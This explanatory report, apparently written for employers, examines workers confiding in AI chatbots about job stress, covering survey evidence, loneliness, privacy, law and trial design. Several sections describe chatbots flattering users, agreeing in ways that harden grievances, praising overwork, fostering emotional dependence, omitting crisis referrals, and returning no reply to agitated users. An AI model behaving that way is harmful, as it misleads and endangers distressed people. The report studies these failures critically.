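Founder Reports, a business content site, surveyed 2,000 employed American adults in July 2026. *Workers trust an AI chatbot more than your workplace wellbeing programme* (Smith, 2026) reports that 42.6% of respondents had talked through work stress with an AI chatbot.

In a survey published in Harvard Business Review, Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury questioned 1,545 American knowledge workers who regularly used AI. *AI is my best friend in my work* (Dobson, 2026) reports that 35% of them used it for emotional support and coping with stress, and 50% for friendship and enjoyment.

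Workday, which sells software for managing staff, sponsored a survey of 2,150 people. HR Brew reports that 37% had turned to AI for companionship. Varoquiers' *AI Makes Work Easier. We Make It Human*, Workday's own account of the survey, adds that the respondents work for large companies around the world and feel less burned out thanks to AI. Workday sells AI features, so it has an interest in the burnout result.

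These surveys asked different questions of different people, so averaging their results makes no sense. Hadley and Wright left out workers who rarely use AI, which raises their figures. In the Founder Reports survey, someone who complained to ChatGPT once about a long meeting would count.

Some people also misunderstand such questions. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 334 people who had ticked "emotional support and mental health needs" as a reason for using AI filled in a longer questionnaire. The researchers excluded 64 (19%), mostly because they had misunderstood what emotional support meant. If the same share of Founder Reports' chatbot users had misunderstood, the true figure would be about 35%, not 43%.

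Even so, using AI for emotional support is common. Luo, Wang and colleagues screened 4,387 people in April 2024, and only about 10% reported using AI for emotional or mental health needs. Their participants came from many countries, so the figures for the two years aren't strictly comparable, but use has very likely increased a lot.

### Whether chatbots take the place of people

In the Founder Reports survey, 10.7% of workers had ever used mental health support from their employer, and 10.8% had told a manager or HR about work-related distress in the past year. Smith compares the first figure with the 42.6% who had used a chatbot and concludes that chatbots are almost four times as widely used.

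But half of the workers had no employer support or didn't know whether they had any. Among the other half, about 21% had used it, which reduces chatbots' lead over employer support to about two to one. So part of the apparent preference for chatbots reflects a lack of known alternatives at work.

Smith also reports that workers under more stress are less comfortable confiding in a manager (12.3%, compared with 26.6% of those under less stress) and more comfortable confiding in a chatbot (28.9%, compared with 9.2%). The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that workers swapped one for the other, as she describes it. A bullying manager would make his staff stressed and reluctant to confide in him even if chatbots didn't exist.

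We can't tell from these figures whom workers would have confided in without a chatbot. Zhang Wen, a psychologist at China's University of International Relations, gives the best account of what happens after people confide in one. In Xia (夏, 2026), *AI时代职场人的心理健康需要更多支持系统*, a China Youth Daily article, she describes her team's research, in which some people felt restored after talking to AI and were more willing to speak to their colleagues and managers, while others withdrew from them. She thinks the difference depends on personality and on how developers design the AI. The article doesn't give the size of each group, so an employer can't assume that either response is typical.

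A chatbot can also displace support from colleagues even if no one confides in it. A new agent who asks the person next to her how to trace a bag also gets to know a colleague, whom she may turn to after a terrible call a month later. If she asks a chatbot, she gets the answer faster but misses a chance to build that relationship. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of the risks AI poses to workers, quotes Bankins and Formosa making this argument. Hadley told Dobson that she no longer contacts colleagues and experts she would once have asked for help.

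An employer might try to preserve contact between colleagues by having them use AI together. Farach, Cambon and colleagues tested this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., who worked in 194 pairs. Half of the pairs wrote a one-page plan using Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk through the plan, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

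The pairs who had to work together scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the rest. Of the pairs who had to work together, 27% produced no document, compared with 4% of the rest. Many couldn't connect to each other. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and the software that marked the plans favoured longer ones, so the true difference may be smaller.

The experiment measured documents and beliefs about AI, not loneliness or support between colleagues, so it can't show whether AI displaces people. It does suggest that a compulsory procedure is a clumsy way to bring colleagues together and that a shared break would be easier to organise.

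### Whether chatbots make people lonely

The research most often cited on AI and loneliness at work is *No person is an island* by Tang and colleagues (2023), which combines four studies of 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. Its theory is that people who work with AI come to miss human company. Some then seek it by helping their colleagues more, but they also feel lonely, sleep badly and drink more after work.

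Architecture & Governance's *Loneliness, Insomnia Linked to Work with AI Systems* describes the Taiwanese study, which followed 166 engineers at a biomedical company for three weeks. Colleagues rated how helpful each engineer was, and family members reported on sleep and drinking. Asking other people was a good idea because someone in a gloomy mood may answer every question negatively. Engineers who worked with AI more often were more likely to be lonely, sleep badly and drink after work. The links were stronger among people who tend to worry about their relationships.

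In the Indonesian study, researchers told some property consultants to use AI as much as possible for three days and others to avoid it. The results were similar to those from the engineers' diaries, except that drinking didn't differ between the two groups. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the diaries, though three days is short.

This research concerns AI that people used to do their work. Tang and colleagues published it in 2023, before many workers were confiding in chatbots, so they could not have studied how doing so affects people. Their findings are a reason to worry about a call center agent who deals with software all day and seldom speaks to a colleague, but they don't show that telling a chatbot about a bad call will make her lonelier.

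The surveys can't settle this either. Dobson reports that 52% of Hadley and Wright's regular AI users felt moderately or highly lonely at work, and only 12% thought AI made them less lonely. But in Digital HR Leaders' *AI, Loneliness and the Future of Connection at Work*, Hadley said that in early results, people who used AI for social support were slightly less lonely than those who used it only for tasks. Perhaps the chatbot helped them a little, or perhaps they readily ask everyone for support, including friends.

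Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, as did almost half of those in severe distress. Heavy users of a chatbot could be lonelier than average even if every conversation made them feel better, just as people who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't.

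A longer trial, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in 2025, only partly solves this problem. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal matters. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so the lonelier ones may have used it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

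Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found more encouraging results over a shorter period. In their experiments, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, and this kept happening over a week of daily use. Both findings could be true, since talking to a chatbot can bring short-term relief but still leave someone with fewer friends later if it replaces enough time with other people.

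On this evidence, occasional venting to a chatbot probably does little to make a worker lonelier. Heavy use is a sign that something is wrong, whether it causes loneliness or results from it. The sensible response is to offer more human contact, since taking the chatbot away would not help someone who turned to it out of loneliness.

Employers can't avoid the issue by buying only AI tools designed for work tasks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in UC Today's *Employees Are Forming Relationships With AI Agents at Work*, warns that people can form relationships with ordinary AI systems they use for work. A customer service agent who asks an assistant to draft forty apologies a day may well tell it how she feels about them.

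### Workers who would otherwise tell no one

A chatbot replaces a human conversation only if that conversation would otherwise have happened. In the Founder Reports survey, 75.2% of workers had done something to hide work-related distress in the past year, and about one in five felt such strain at least weekly but had no formal support, had nobody to talk to at work, and did not use a chatbot. Without a chatbot, people like these may not talk to anyone about their distress.

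Zhang explains that a machine can be easier to talk to than a person because people don't worry about what it will think of them or about burdening it. An agent who lost her temper with a grieving caller may be too ashamed to tell her supervisor, and unwilling to burden a friend who has just had the same kind of day. She can tell a chatbot what she said and how she feels about it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues asked 270 people who repeatedly used ChatGPT for emotional support how helpful they found it. Seventy-three percent called it helpful or very helpful, 26% a little helpful, and one person not helpful at all. One reason they gave was that they could express themselves freely. More than three-quarters had a full-time or part-time job, but the study did not focus on work problems.

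The ratings are bound to be high, because people who found ChatGPT useless would have stopped using it and so left the group. Also, 58% of participants had seen a therapist at some point, including 13% who were seeing one at the time. Many users evidently have other people to talk to and choose a chatbot as well.

People who confide in a chatbot may hide a crisis from those close to them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had recently left a job in public health policy. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. Nobody can know whether she would have told one of them if she hadn't had a chatbot.

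Her case is a strong reason for chatbots to keep encouraging people to tell someone, but it gives employers little reason to forbid workers from confiding in a chatbot. A ban would be almost impossible to enforce on people's own phones. It would also discourage workers from telling a counsellor that they had been using a chatbot, which the counsellor ought to know.

### How agreement can feed a grievance

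Xia's article describes a worker, given the pseudonym Li Ran, who opens a chatbot at 11 p.m. She writes that she put a lot into a project, that a colleague took the results, and that it feels deeply unfair. The chatbot replies that her feelings are legitimate and offers her a hug, and she feels that someone has finally understood her.

So far this is harmless and probably kind. Zhang is concerned about the next reply. If the chatbot continues in the same spirit and tells Li Ran that it certainly was unfair and that they did it on purpose, she may get angrier the longer she thinks about it and avoid her colleague the next day. The chatbot's reply is based only on what she wrote, and she doesn't know whether they did it on purpose.

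Agreement can build on itself, because a language model writes each reply using the conversation so far. Once "they did it on purpose" is in the chat, both Li Ran and the model may treat it as established. She might then ask why her colleague hates her, and an agreeable model will suggest some reasons.

Zhang suggests that after acknowledging the worker's feelings, the chatbot should ask her how the credit was decided and what her colleague took. He may have presented her slides as his own, or their manager may have left her name off an email without him noticing. If he did steal the credit, she will need dates, drafts and messages to prove it, so checking the facts helps her either way.

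Suppose an airline agent tells a chatbot that her supervisor keeps giving her the worst callers. If the chatbot agrees that she is being punished, it could start a feud between her and her supervisor. A better reply would acknowledge that she is worn out and ask whether her colleagues' calls have got worse too. They probably have if the airline has just introduced a customer service chatbot that takes the calm passengers. The reply could then help her write a two-sentence message asking her supervisor for a break after difficult calls, and suggest that she talk to somebody on the same shift.

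Zhang's team has built an experimental AI that describes a dispute from the viewpoints of the user, the colleague and the manager, and simulates how different responses might turn out. This could help a worker reconsider a fixed view of the dispute, but the colleague's viewpoint is only the model's guess. The AI ought to present such guesses as questions for the worker to ask the colleague. Otherwise, the worker may replace their own assumptions about the colleague with the model's.

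Asking a worker to consider the other side can also be wrong. If a client has groped a nurse, a chatbot that always tries to balance viewpoints would be no better than one that always agrees. She needs to know how to report him, whether she has to treat him again, and who can go with her to make the complaint.

### Too much warmth

Developers decide much of this in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the worker writes anything. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave six models three different system prompts. One was blank, one asked the model to be supportive, empathetic and friendly, and one told it to "strongly validate the user's feelings" in very warm language.

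Each model then answered 80 messages about work or study stress, eating, loneliness, and alcohol or drugs. In every message, someone described an unhealthy habit and wanted the model to go along with it. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 2, and the researchers checked a tenth of the scores themselves. The table shows some of the average scores.

| What the scores measured | Blank prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
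|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Practical help | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Recognising the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggesting human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

The strongly validating prompt made replies less safe in all four subjects, including work and study stress. It didn't make them more empathetic than the ordinary supportive prompt did. An employer who asks a vendor for the warmest possible chatbot may therefore lose a good deal of safety without gaining any empathy.

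One message came from a person rewriting an assignment for the tenth time at 3 a.m. after cancelling plans with friends. Most of the models praised this "unwavering commitment to excellence" and helped polish the text. A nurse who has volunteered for her sixth night shift in a row might well get the same reply.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2, stayed about as safe under every prompt, so the choice of model matters as well as the wording of the prompt. The scores are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong, since the researchers wrote the messages to provoke failure and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The comparison between prompts is more useful because every model answered the same messages under all three.

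### When a worker is in danger

A tool for everyday work stress will sometimes receive a message from someone who is thinking about suicide. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 models handled such messages. Mental health clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models then judged the replies against these lists.

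The models rarely wrote anything harmful and usually noticed that the person was in crisis, but they were worse at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinician had requested for connecting the person with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Even the best model did this in 15.9% of such conversations.

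The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete replies more closely and found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to human help. Together, the two figures imply that the chatbot offered no such route in about 2% of recognised crises. In a further 4 or 5%, it mentioned help earlier in the conversation but not in its last reply, the one a desperate person is most likely to act on.

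Two per cent is still too high if the chatbot is the only protection. The test also counted only crises that the models recognised. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. The models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. A tired agent who writes "I can't do this any more" may mean the job, the shift or her life, and a chatbot ought to ask which she means.

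A model can also mention a helpline and then do harm in the same reply. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), current models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. At work, a request for help with a goodbye message to the team is usually harmless, but it might not be after a week of hopeless messages, and a chatbot given only the latest request can't distinguish the two cases.

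Long conversations are a particular concern for workers who return to the same chatbot every night. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Google model. Eighteen contained at least one serious failing, most often flattery or excessive agreement (15 conversations) and encouraging emotional dependence (10). The testers were trying to make the model fail, so these figures don't measure how often it fails in normal use.

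Safety software can fail too. One model in the test returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because a filter blocked it. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with an increasingly agitated user, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. An agitated worker who gets no reply from her employer's tool might reasonably conclude that nobody wants to hear from her.

Employers therefore shouldn't rely on the model to detect a crisis before it shows someone how to get help. A button that reaches a person should always be on the screen and be easy to use. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that OpenAI has given ChatGPT a way to contact someone the user trusts, but that people in crisis may struggle to set it up. An employer can do better by setting up a helpline number in advance and checking that it works in the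 worker's own country, since Rein and colleagues tested only English conversations and mostly American services.

### Who can read what a worker writes

A conversation with a chatbot is usually less private than a session with a counsellor, though workers may assume otherwise. How private it is depends largely on whose account and device they use.

If an employer provides the chatbot account, its administrators can often search or export conversations. If a worker uses her own account on a work laptop, monitoring software may still record what she types. Using her own account on her own phone is safest, because her employer normally has no way to see the conversations.

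The company that runs the chatbot stores the conversations, at least for a while. Its staff may read some of them to investigate safety problems, and many consumer services use chats to train new models unless the user opts out. A promise that the employer will never see a conversation does not prevent any of this.

Some employers offer wellbeing tools through a health insurer, and the insurer may receive information about who uses them. If a worker claims that her job has made her ill, the insurer handling the claim may ask for records of what she said about her health.

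If a worker sues her employer over stress, the employer's lawyers may ask for her chats as evidence. If she once told the chatbot that her divorce was the real problem, they could use that against her. In the United States, a therapist's notes have strong protection. In 1996, the Supreme Court refused to let lawyers see a social worker's notes from counselling a police officer who had shot a man on duty. But that protection is for licensed therapists, so a worker can't count on it covering a chatbot. Deleting chats may not keep them out of court either. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, although the order later ended.

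Privacy can conflict with safety, because a chatbot that keeps every conversation private can't send help. It is probably best to send urgent alerts to a clinician or crisis team outside the company, never to a supervisor, and to tell workers this before they write anything. A worker who later learns that a private chat reached her manager is unlikely to ask for help again.

### How support turns into a score

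An employer can misuse a support tool without reading any conversations. Suppose an airline gets a monthly count of how often each team of agents uses a reflection chatbot, to help it decide whether to renew the contract. Someone notices that one team uses it twice as much as the others and asks the team's supervisor why, and she asks her agents. At the next appraisal, the supervisor writes that one of them "needs a lot of support" as a criticism of that agent's attitude.

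Zhang argues that companies shouldn't measure success by the number or length of conversations. Frequent use may mean that the cause of the stress is still there, or that workers have become dependent on the chatbot. Low use may mean that workers are fine, too busy, or afraid that someone is watching.

A tool used during conversations with clients could do more damage. Care-Pilot, an assistant that offers agents a kinder interpretation of a rude client's behavior, could record how often each agent ignored its advice. If the company scored agents on this, they would learn to click on every message and pretend to find it helpful, which would add to the surface acting they already do with clients.

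Removing names doesn't stop workers in small teams from being identified. For example, a dashboard might show that four of ten agents discussed burnout with the chatbot in May. If one agent moves to another team and the June figure is three of nine, her old supervisor can work out that she was one of the four, provided nobody else's behaviour has changed. A manager can do the same subtraction in a larger group by comparing two reports whose groups differ by one person.

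The clinical psychologist Jo Burrell warns in *AI mental health tools* that people will stop using a tool if they suspect it monitors them. Her article is an opinion piece, not a study, but the warning fits the survey finding that most workers already hide their distress. An employer who wants to know how staff are doing can use an anonymous survey that is separate from the chatbot.

### What the law covers

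Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this ban doesn't cover all software that estimates whether an agent is burned out.

The Commission reads the ban as covering only conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, and not from the words they type. Software that marks an agent as angry based on her voice is therefore illegal, but software that reaches the same conclusion from her messages appears to fall outside the ban. The distinction makes little sense to the agent, since her messages may reveal more than her voice. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could still interpret it more broadly.

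Call centres need to be especially careful with voice analysis. The guidelines allow them to detect anger in a customer's voice, for example to help the agent cope, but not in the agent's. A system that analyses whole calls would have to exclude the agent's voice. The medical exception doesn't help much, because the Commission does not accept general monitoring for stress or burnout as a medical use. A spoken wellbeing chatbot that guesses a worker's mood from her tone could therefore break the law, even though a typed one would not.

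EU data protection law gives some protection to workers who confide in a chatbot. It applies to text, and it gives extra protection to health information, which would include a worker's account of her panic attacks. Her employer can seldom rely on her consent to use this information, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer. If a company collects data to support staff, it can't simply reuse that data to appraise them. It should also assess the risks before introducing a chatbot, and workers can generally ask to see what data the company holds about them.

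Workers in the United States have less protection. Employers can usually monitor company accounts and devices, particularly if they have told staff that they do. Federal disability law requires employers to keep confidential the medical information they collect through voluntary health programmes, but it is unclear how far this covers a casual chat about a bad day. The main US law on medical privacy applies to health insurers and care providers, but not to most general chatbots.

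Several states have begun to limit AI therapy, but these laws mostly concern what companies may offer and how they advertise it. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The 11 reflection questions that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested would probably count as self-help if an employer called them a way to think through a problem. Offering them as a treatment for burnout would be much riskier, especially since they come from cognitive behavioural therapy.

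Nevada doesn't allow companies to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are AI and restricts the sale and sharing of what users write. These laws don't stop a worker from confiding in an ordinary chatbot. State rules are changing quickly, so an employer with staff in several states needs to check each state's rules before it buys a chatbot.

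### Minimum safeguards

Some failures are worse than others, so a company shouldn't pick and choose among safeguards. It should not offer a chatbot for emotional support unless someone is available to help in a crisis and supervisors cannot see who uses the tool. The table lists these and other minimum safeguards, with the failure each one prevents.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A button on every screen that reaches a person or a local crisis line at any hour | The model misses a crisis, leaves out a helpline or returns no reply |
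| Urgent alerts that go to clinicians outside the company, as workers know in advance | A supervisor learns about a worker's crisis, or nobody does |
| A moderately warm prompt, tested on difficult messages before launch and after every update | The chatbot praises overwork or goes along with a harmful plan |
| Replies to disputes that ask about facts and suggest someone to talk to | Agreement turns a suspicion into a grievance |
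| Voluntary use, with counselling and supervisors' check-ins kept at their current level | The chatbot replaces human support |
| No access for the employer to conversations or to the names of users | Workers stay silent, or suffer for what they wrote |
| Usage reports only for large groups, with no way to compare reports that differ by one person | A manager works out who is struggling |
| A written ban on using any of the data for appraisals, pay or dismissal | Support becomes a measure of attitude |
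| No estimates of workers' emotions, whether from voice, face, typing or text | The employer breaks EU law, or exploits the gap in it |
| Quick deletion, and a plain notice about what vendors, insurers and courts might see | A worker writes something that she would have told only a counsellor |

Many workers will keep using their own chatbots whatever their employer buys. A company can still help them with a one-page guide that explains how to reach a counsellor, what the counsellor will keep private, and why it is risky to write about a breakdown on a work laptop.

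## Testing whether a support tool helps

A support tool can have every safeguard in place and still not help the people who use it. Employers have few existing experiments to learn from. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, an October 2026 review, found 43 relevant studies, only three of which were randomised. A large employer can run its own trial.

Imagine an airline whose call centre has 166 teams of 12 agents. A vendor offers it a chatbot that helps agents think through a bad call. The airline should write down how it will judge the chatbot before any agent uses it. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to search the results for a number that has improved.

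### State what is causing the strain

The airline needs to test a claim that could turn out to be false. "The chatbot will support wellbeing" is a poor choice because almost any good news would seem to confirm it. If agents say that they keep going over hostile calls afterwards, the airline could test whether agents who can spend ten minutes with the chatbot after such a call are less exhausted by clients six months later than agents who get the same ten minutes without it.

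If agents mostly complain about the length of the queue, there is little reason to expect the chatbot to help, and the airline can hire more agents instead of running the trial.

### Choose one main outcome

If a tool is useless, a trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes still has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect. The airline should therefore use one outcome to judge whether the tool helps and treat the others as secondary.

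| Outcome | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validated exhaustion scale | Measures lasting strain with questions that researchers have already tested | Many people may not answer |
| Rating at the end of each shift | Takes seconds and shows when an effect starts or fades | Mostly reflects that day's calls |
| Sick leave | Comes from staff records, so it covers everyone | Also depends on infections and sick pay |
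| Resignations | Cover everyone and matter to the employer | Too rare to reveal a modest effect |
| Contact with colleagues | Can reveal that the tool is displacing human support | Doesn't measure how agents feel |

An exhaustion scale is the best main outcome. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is one good choice. It has 19 questions, gives scores from 0 to 100 and scores burnout from dealing with clients separately.

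*Reducing Burnout for 911 Dispatchers and Call Takers* (Linos, Ruffini and Wilcoxen, 2019) describes a randomised trial that used this scale with 536 emergency call handlers in nine American cities. For six weeks, half of them got a weekly email with a colleague's story and an invitation to share their own anonymously. When the emails ended, burnout did not differ significantly between the groups. Four months later, it was 8 points lower among those who had received the emails, an effect size of about 0.4. Only about 29% of people answered the surveys, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But a trial that stopped at six weeks would have missed it, so the airline should wait six months.

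A single rating at the end of a shift can't replace the scale. In *Within- and between-person factor structure of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory*, between 59% and 70% of the variation in daily burnout answers came from the same person answering differently from day to day, so a bad rating may only reflect a bad shift. Averages over several shifts are much better. If 65% of the variation is from day to day, and the days are independent, about 84% of the variation in ten-shift averages reflects lasting differences between people.

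A trial needs many participants to detect a change in resignations. If 15% of agents normally leave within six months, detecting a fall to 12% would take about 2,000 people per group, and more if the trial assigned whole teams rather than individuals. Sick leave may not change at all. In Linos and colleagues' trial, burnout fell but sick leave did not change significantly.

The airline should also ask agents how often in the past week they talked to a colleague about a difficult client. *An integrated workplace mental health intervention in a policing context* includes support from colleagues among its planned measures. If these conversations become rarer in the chatbot teams than in the other teams, the chatbot may be replacing them.

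### Why popularity is not wellbeing

Vendors often offer easier measures, such as ratings of the tool's messages. These ratings don't show how an agent feels by the end of her shift. Care-Pilot's messages scored well, but the tool didn't clearly reduce strain in a simulation with 20 people.

Time spent with a chatbot is also a poor measure of whether it helps. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) randomly offered a wellness programme to 3,300 of 4,834 university employees. Many took part, but 40 of the 42 outcomes did not change significantly in the first year. In one of the two exceptions, staff became more likely to say that management made their health and safety a priority, but this effect later disappeared. An employer who measured only whether staff felt cared for would have concluded at the time that the programme worked.

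Low use doesn't prove that a support tool failed, either. In any given week, only 2 to 16% of the emergency call handlers clicked through to the site where colleagues shared stories, but they could read one story in the email without clicking.

Client satisfaction depends on what the client hears, so an agent can earn excellent ratings by hiding her anger all day, even though hiding it may exhaust her.

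### Choose a fair comparison

The airline could compare three groups of agents. The first gets the chatbot and ten paid minutes to use it after a hostile call. The second gets the same ten minutes to spend as they like. The third carries on as before and waits six months for whichever option works better, much as some staff wait for the chatbot in the Nuffield Foundation's Oxford trial.

The decision to buy the software should be based on comparing the chatbot group with the break group, since both get the same time off. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress overall, but the reduction was not significant when the comparison group had something else to do.

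Studies differ in the activities or materials they choose for the comparison group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games. *Tackling burnout in Australian doctors* describes a plan to give the comparison group self-care materials.

A harder test would compare the chatbot with a call from a colleague. An experienced agent on a rota could phone within the hour and ask what happened. This is the right comparison for an airline that could afford either, and the emergency call handlers' results suggest that even simple contact between colleagues can help. An airline that already runs such a rota should test the chatbot against it before cutting the rota.

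### Work out how many teams are needed

The number of people needed in each group, if the airline assigned agents one by one, is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392.

- The 0.2 is the effect the airline wants to be able to detect, in standard deviations. On the Copenhagen scale it would be about 4 points, judging by the emergency call handlers' scores. Because the formula squares this number, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

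- The 1.96 sets the 5% level. If the chatbot does nothing, chance will still produce a significant difference in one trial out of 20.

- The 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true effect is 0.2, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

- The 2 at the front is there because both groups' averages are uncertain, and the uncertainties add up.

But the airline should assign whole teams rather than individuals, since teammates share tips. Linos and colleagues assigned individuals within each emergency call centre and acknowledged that people who didn't receive the emails might have benefited too. Any such benefit would make the programme look less effective than it was.

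Assigning whole teams means the trial needs more people. Agents on one team share a supervisor and a shift, so their answers tend to be similar, and the twelfth agent adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation in scores that lies between teams. It ranges from 0 if teams don't matter to 1 if everyone on a team gives the same answer. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain how to allow for it. The airline multiplies the number of people it would need if it assigned agents individually by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.55, where 12 is the size of a team and 0.05 is the intraclass correlation.

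Finally, it divides by the share of people it expects to answer the last survey, here 70%.

| Step | Calculation | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Assign agents one by one | 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² | 392 people |
| Assign teams instead | 392 × 1.55 | 608 people, or 51 teams |
| Allow for 30% dropout | 608 / 0.7 | 869 people, or 73 teams |

Two groups would therefore need 146 teams, or 1,752 agents. The allowance for dropout is cautious, since 73 teams per group is the right number if whole teams stop answering. If the dropouts are scattered at random, a more exact formula that Rutterford and colleagues describe gives about 65 per group.

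### How far to trust the assumptions

An effect of 0.2 may be realistic for the airline, although two reviews found larger averages. *Digital health interventions for reducing occupational burnout in nurses* pooled 28 studies and found an average effect of 0.47. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 0.30 across 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots, but the results varied enormously and few of the trials involved stress at work. The scripted chatbot in Malawi had an effect of only 0.1 to 0.2, and a tool's advantage over a break is likely to be smaller than its advantage over nothing. If the airline planned for 0.47 and the true effect was 0.2, it would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the effect.

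The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that team membership accounts for, is harder to guess. It was 6% for exhaustion in *Subgroup Splits in Diverse Work Teams* and 3.6% for burnout among factory crews in *Technostress, psychosocial safety climate, and worker well-being in automated manufacturing*, so 5% is reasonable. But it was 24% for exhaustion among nursing teams in *The role of collective affective commitment*. The airline can calculate its own figure from an earlier staff survey.

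Dropout is just as uncertain. It averaged 12 to 17% in the trials that *Physical activity interventions delivered through digital health technology* reviewed, but more than 70% of the emergency call handlers didn't answer.

The airline can reduce the number of teams it needs by surveying everyone before the trial and adjusting the results for their initial scores. An agent who was exhausted in January will probably still be fairly exhausted in July, and the adjustment removes that predictable part of the variation. For their planned trial, De Vaan and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.5 between scores before and after coaching.

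| Change to the plan | Teams in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| Adjust for earlier scores that correlate at 0.5 with later ones | 55 |
| Intraclass correlation is 0.24 | 170 |
| Only 28% of agents answer | Up to 181 |
| Look for an effect of 0.42 instead of 0.2 | 17 |

With 55 teams in each group, the airline could run all three groups and have one team left over to try out the software.

The effect size of 0.42 comes from *Effectiveness of an intervention for prevention and treatment of burnout*, which treated a 5-point change as meaningful on an exhaustion scale with a standard deviation of 12. An employer who would pay only for a benefit that large can run a much smaller trial, but the trial will probably miss lesser benefits.

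Few call centres have even 34 teams. If a call centre split ten teams into two groups, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.76 or more, which is larger than any chatbot is likely to have. Assigning its 120 agents individually and adjusting for earlier scores would lower this to 0.53, but agents might pass on what they learn to the other group. Such an employer would do better to join a trial with other companies. It can still use a small pilot to check whether the chatbot breaks down or annoys people, as long as nobody presents the pilot as evidence that the chatbot works.

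### Ask for consent, then assign the teams

The airline should ask agents to join and give them the first survey before anyone knows which teams will get the chatbot. If it asked afterwards, agents who dislike AI might refuse only in the chatbot teams, leaving participants there who are keener on AI and no longer comparable with those in other teams. The airline should also find out early how many agents will join. *Effectiveness of a Brief Internet-Based Workplace Training Program to Support Help Seeking* describes a trial that had to recruit more workplaces because far fewer than the planned 25 to 35 people per workplace joined.

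An agent can't choose which group her team is in, but she should be free to refuse the chatbot, the surveys or the use of her staff records, and to change her mind later. Her supervisor shouldn't know what she decided. If she refuses the chatbot, she should still get the ten minutes, so that the time isn't a reward for confiding in software. Bhattacharjee and colleagues let people in the 11-question study skip any question or withdraw, and told them where to find support if the session upset them.

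Linos and colleagues didn't tell the emergency call handlers everything they were testing. That may be defensible for a few friendly emails, but not for a chatbot that stores what agents say about their lives.

Somebody outside the call centre should then use a random number generator to choose which teams get the chatbot. Grouping the teams by site and shift first, and choosing at random within each group, keeps the night teams from all getting it.

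### How the results can mislead

People often recover without help. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), distress scores fell by 9.84 points in a month among people who had used a chatbot and by 7.26 points in the control group. The difference was 2.58 points, so without a control group the chatbot's effect would have seemed nearly four times as large. If people at the airline also recover without help, scores will improve in all three groups. *The effectiveness of online acceptance and commitment therapy-based interventions* reviewed seven studies that measured burnout. In two of them, people who took a programme improved, but not significantly more than the comparison group.

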